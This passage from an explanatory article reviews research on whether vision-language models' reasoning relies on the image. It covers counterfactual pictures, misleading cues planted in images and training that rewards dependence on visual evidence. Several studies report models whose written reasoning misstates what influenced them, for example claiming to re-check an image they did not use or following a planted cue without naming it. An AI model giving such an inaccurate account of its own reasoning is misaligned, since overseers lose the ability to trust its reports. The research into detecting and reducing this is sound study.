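| Locating objects | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that perception tasks don't need step-by-step reasoning, which may only distract the model. In mathematics, a model that has read the diagram can do most of the remaining reasoning in text. When a question involved several images, the models described each one and then reasoned from the descriptions. Logic and algorithm puzzles depend more on reasoning about the picture itself. On these puzzles, larger models tended to do better with step-by-step reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse.

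The other eight were reasoning models. Five with downloadable weights did only slightly better on average than the models they were built from, perhaps because their training concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved much more, by 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the losses may not apply to newer ones. In the simulated homes described earlier, GPT-6 Astra counted nearby objects about twice as accurately at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest.

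To find out which steps go wrong, Jin and colleagues had o4-mini turn parts of the mathematics and logic problems into small, separate questions called probes. A visual probe might ask which triangles in a diagram are similar. A textual probe might give the equation that follows from the diagram and ask for its solution. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones, and their visual scores correlated more strongly with how well they did on the full problems.

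This correlation across models fits the idea that reasoning about the picture is the main obstacle. But nobody matched the two sets of probes for difficulty, so equations may just be easier than diagrams. A manual check also found faults in 7% of the mathematics probes and 11.5% of the logic probes.

### Looking less as the text grows

Jin and colleagues also divided each reasoning text into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark sentences expressing doubt about the model's reading of the image, such as "Let me double-check the image", and, separately, those expressing doubt about its argument. Doubts about the argument became more common until about the middle of the text and then declined, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start.

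Looking at the image less is sometimes harmless, since someone who has copied the lengths from a diagram can solve the equation without looking back. The decline matters when the copied lengths are wrong, and the counts don't measure how often that happened.

A measurement of attention weights inside the network also supports this. These weights determine how much each earlier piece of the input contributes when a model chooses its next word. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking reasoned, the weights shifted from the image to the model's own text. Some of this shift is expected because the text keeps growing and the image doesn't, and the measurement doesn't show that the shift causes mistakes.

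Lyu and colleagues have evidence that lost attention isn't the main problem. They began the model's reasoning with a false sentence about the picture, then compared replies that accepted the sentence with replies that recovered from it. The replies that accepted it still gave the picture at least 74% as much attention as those that recovered, and in most comparisons the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling the weight on the image in two models changed their recovery rates by only −2.7 to +4.7 points. However, they measured attention over only the first 100 tokens after the false sentence, so a decline later in a long text could still do harm.

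How often a model recovers from a false sentence also depends on where the sentence appears. When Lyu and colleagues moved it from the model's reasoning to the user's message, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%. The rate for Gemma-4-26B, the best of the ten models at correcting its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%. A model's deference to its own text therefore does not come only from a general tendency to accept any text it is given.

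### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on counterfactual images, which are altered to contradict what is usual. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, so that mammals had five legs and birds had three, and asked the models how many legs each animal had.

A model has to read an image correctly before it can answer a hypothetical question about it. Suppose we show it a picture of a five-legged puma and ask how many legs the animal would have if it lost one. A model that starts from four legs will subtract correctly but answer three instead of four.

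Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but their accuracy averaged 2.12% on pictures of animals with an added leg. Of the three reasoning models, o3 scored 0.9%, o4-mini 0.2% and Gemini zero. Claude also scored zero, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 9.5%.

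The full test has seven kinds of picture, including altered logos, flags and game boards. Accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers were ones that would be right for the usual, unaltered version. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, where they scored 27–44% and the other two models about 9%. Reasoning may have helped there because a chessboard can be checked square by square.

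Prompts that told the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, raised accuracy only marginally. Showing them solved examples of altered animals didn't help. It is easy to see how a model could write steps without any benefit:

1. The animal is a puma.
2. Pumas have four legs.
3. The answer is four.

The conclusion follows, but the reasoning uses only one fact from the picture, the name of the animal. More useful steps would count the legs in the picture: two at the front, one under the belly and two at the back, for a total of five.

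Vo and colleagues compared accuracy with reasoning length on a set of questions and found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning grew longer, then fell. This is only a correlation, since the models chose how much to write and may have written most about the pictures that confused them. For 36.1% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning, so it made many of its mistakes when answering directly.

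### Did the model miss the leg or overrule it?

A model might answer "four" because it failed to detect the fifth leg in the picture, or because it detected the leg but its prior knowledge overrode the visual information. Both causes produce the same wrong answer, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the parts of these models that turn a picture into numbers. The classifier was right about the legs 95.26% of the time, so the encoders' output contained the difference. The test requires access to a model's internals, so it can't have covered the five commercial models. A classifier trained to find a detail may also find it when the rest of the network would not.

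Removing the background from the pictures raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that a familiar setting prompts the familiar answer. But a plain background could also make the object easier to see, and some failures look like misperception. Accuracy was 17.6% on altered shoe logos but 0.4% on altered car logos, which take up much less of the picture.

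Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to remove this difficulty by using clearly visible parts, mostly in small numbers. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six, and offered four possible answers. People saw each picture for at most 25 seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. With reasoning switched off, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

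Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, got 64.6% of those right. These scores on altered pictures are much higher than the 2% on animals with an extra leg, but the difference doesn't show how much models have improved, because this test is easier. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, and some changes are hard to miss, such as a giraffe with five heads.

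When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number of parts 77% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have produced more varied errors. That is reasonable, but a model that overlooked the change would also give the usual number. The models gave the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added. A missing ear is probably easier to overlook than an extra one, which may explain the difference.

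Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how the models handled the same pictures. The table shows the average gain on altered pictures.

| Change | Models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 4 | 3.8 |
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 |
| Everything blurred except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| More attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 |

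The last change adds nothing to the picture, so the gain suggests that some models had the information but didn't fully use it. The gain is small, recovering less than a tenth of the 42-point drop from ordinary to altered pictures. It is also probably overstated, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried twelve settings and kept the best one for each model. Models also did worse with more parts, falling from 69% with two to 20% with seven or more, so ordinary trouble with counting accounts for some of the errors.

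These results suggest that prior knowledge does override visual information in models, but they don't show how often. With the redrawn pictures of animals, the wrong number of legs was still present at the end of the network, which supports the same conclusion for three small models.

The 3.8-point gain from reasoning is one of the few direct measurements of whether reasoning helps with counterfactual images. It comes from a single run of two Qwen and two Gemma models, each allowed up to 16,384 tokens. The sampling settings changed along with the reasoning, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. Alzahrani and colleagues didn't turn on reasoning for the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

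### Hiding or changing the evidence

Text-based tests of faithfulness change a hint or a written step. With an image, researchers can also change the evidence. For example, they could cover the television in the living room photograph and ask again how dark the room would be if the television were off. A model that relied on the picture should now say that it can't tell. If it still describes the glow of the screen, the description must have come from something other than the picture, perhaps from what living rooms usually contain.

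Jin and colleagues similarly hid crucial parts of their images behind a mosaic. The reasoning models sensibly expressed more doubt, both about the image and about their own arguments. But this doubt had little effect on the outcome, and the models often answered anyway.

Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment called VisualSwap, which replaces the picture while the model is reasoning. Models wrote that they were looking again but didn't revise their conclusions to fit the new picture. A sentence like "Looking at the image again, the cap is red" is therefore poor evidence that the model has checked the cap.

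A sentence that claims to describe the image can even make a model less likely to check it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, adding "Looking at the image" to the start of the false sentence lowered the recovery rate on everyday scenes for all ten models. When the models accepted a false sentence, they almost never wrote that it conflicted with the image. In more than half of the recoveries, they didn't mention the conflict either, so the final answer sometimes reflected the image better than the reasoning did.

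### Planting a cue in the picture

Another test puts a misleading cue in the picture and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the image, such as a hint written on the photograph or a thicker box around one object. Each cue pointed to the right answer in one version of the question and to the wrong one in another.

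They then looked at cases where a model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. They counted the reasoning as faithful only if it named the cue as a reason for the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning named the cue far more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even the reinforcement-trained models mentioned image cues less often than text cues.

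This comparison is limited because the researchers had only OpenAI's summary of o4-mini's reasoning. A thick box is also a subtler cue than a sentence that states the answer, so the difference may come partly from subtlety rather than from the use of an image.

Some of the unfaithful replies were easy to catch because they were also unsound. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning. To a careful reader, it is a sign that something other than the written argument determined the answer, though it doesn't reveal the cue.

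A model that mentions a misleading cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and marked a wrong answer in the picture, the text or both. The table covers 50 scenes for which the model had answered correctly without any cue.

| Misleading cue | Chose the marked answer | Chose it without mentioning any cue |
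|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 44 | 40 |
| In the picture and the text | 49 | 6 |

With the second cue added, the model made more mistakes but mentioned a cue more often, so the last column alone makes it look much improved. In 35 of its 49 wrong answers with both cues, it mentioned only the text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't check whether the model could identify the marks in the picture if asked, so it may have been unable to report what had influenced it.

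The newer Qwen3.5-9B was misled less often. It followed the cue in the picture in 8 of 48 scenes. When both cues were present, it followed them in 24 and always mentioned at least one.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to give its visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues, but this didn't make it more accurate. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the marked answer 39 times. On recoloured photographs, the share of answers that followed the misleading cues rose from 83% to 95%.

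Task difficulty complicates all of these tests. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that questions with one right answer can't separate how hard a task is from how faithful the reasoning is. Following a hint makes more sense for a model that can barely judge which object is closer than for one that can judge it easily. Restricting the test to questions the model gets right without a cue helps, but Qwen2.5-VL got only 50 of the original 100 polygon questions right, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

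### Training a model to depend on the picture

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by covering evidence in images. For example, given a photograph of a man and a question about what is written on his shirt, a program works out which parts of the picture matter and makes two altered copies, one with the shirt covered and one with something irrelevant covered. During training, the model sees all three versions and has to mark the regions it relies on, write its reasoning and give an answer.

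| Picture | Right answer | Wrong answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reward | No reward | Penalty |
| Shirt covered | Largest penalty | Penalty | Reward |
| Something else covered | Reward | No reward | Penalty |

The training penalizes the model most for giving the right answer when the shirt is covered, because the model can't have read that answer from the picture. The third version keeps the model from learning to answer "unknown" whenever any part of the picture is covered. The model also earns points for marking the relevant regions and using the required format. For each question, the training compares four replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

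Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 images. In a separate test, they covered the evidence in the image, and the trained model correctly declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT, two other models that refer to regions of the image as they reason. When they replaced the whole picture, the trained model declined 61.4% of the time. It was also less likely than the other two to give a right answer while marking the wrong region (5.6%, against 11.0% and 11.6%).

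The comparison gives DeFacto an advantage because it was trained to respond "unknown" in this situation. Even so, it answered more than a third of the questions whose evidence wasn't visible. The test also doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

Xu and colleagues' model was more accurate than the original Qwen model on all fifteen sets of ordinary questions they compared. For example, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on general questions about photographs and from 92.0% to 94.0% on questions about documents. Some of the training pictures came from the same collections as the test questions, so training on similar material may explain part of the improvement.

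Their attempts to isolate the causes are less convincing. Ordinary supervised training, without covered pictures, lowered the document score from 92.0% to 51.9%, so a method that beats this version by a wide margin may have done little more than avoid that damage. Another version, without the special rewards for covered pictures, scored 12.6 points lower than the full method on questions about spatial relations. But it also lacked the reward for marking the right regions, so either missing reward could explain the gap.

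In a smaller but cleaner experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained two models on examples of reasoning in which a false opening sentence is checked against the picture and corrected. They trained a control version of each model on the same questions with true opening sentences. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate rose from 61% to 88% after training on the corrections, and to 70% after the control training. MiMo-VL-7B's rate rose from 70% to 85% after training on the corrections, but fell from 70% to 59% after the control training.

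The improvement carried over to false sentences that began "Looking at the image", which the training hadn't included. This is good evidence that models can learn to check a written claim against a picture, at least when the claim is similar in form to those in training.

A prompt to check the image was a weaker substitute. Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence raised the recovery rate on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. But on charts, it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery rate by 14.5 points. It also led that model to reject some true sentences, cutting its accuracy on those questions from 100% to 80%.

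### Looking again with image tools

A model that can crop or enlarge part of a picture doesn't have to rely on its first description. If it has written that the puma in a photograph has four legs, it can crop the photograph to its lower half and count again. The crop keeps the original detail, unlike the generated pictures that made a model less accurate at imagining moves on a tabletop. Cropping also removes some of the surroundings, which might keep the model from giving the usual answer for a familiar scene.

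Jin and colleagues give an example in which this works. When o3 was shown a picture with the key information hidden, it zoomed in on the hidden part, found too little detail and declined to answer. In another example, a model used one tool to find the queens on a chessboard and then ran code to solve the puzzle. These are single cases, but the second shows that a tool can supply exact data, as the coordinates did in the puzzle about cubes.

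*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether a better view helps. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, includes altered pictures of animals, clothing and everyday objects, as well as brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan. To make the test hard, the prompts remind the model of what is usual before asking about the picture. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%.

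Showing the original picture beside the altered one raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, including by 7.8 points for GPT-5. It lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-12B, perhaps because comparing two pictures is an additional task.

Crops and enlargements helped the two commercial models. GPT-5 gained 4.5 points from crops, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 from enlargements. For the six models with downloadable weights, the better of the two aids changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. On counting questions, enlargement lowered the average score by 3.1 points. A model still has to count the wings in an enlarged image of a bird, and it may instead answer two because birds normally have two.

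Sun and colleagues prepared these views around the part of the picture that mattered. A model working alone would also have to choose whether to look again and where. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini image tools, it used them on fewer than a third of the questions, and its accuracy on their altered pictures rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. Accuracy was higher when the model spent longer using the tools, which is encouraging, but the model chose when to do this, so the extra time may not be the cause.

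Training a model to use tools doesn't guarantee better answers either. DeepEyes was trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in on unclear parts of a picture, but in Xu and colleagues' tests it scored below the Qwen model it was built from on all twelve test sets where they report scores for both. Some of the differences are so large that the test set-up may partly explain them. On reading text in photographs, for example, DeepEyes scored 40.4% and the Qwen model 79.1%.

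Even a capable model may choose the wrong tool. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to reason with tools, it tended to choose tools for text and numbers, such as a calculator, over those that would have given it a better look at the image. A calculator can't correct the mistake if the model enters four legs because it expected to see four.
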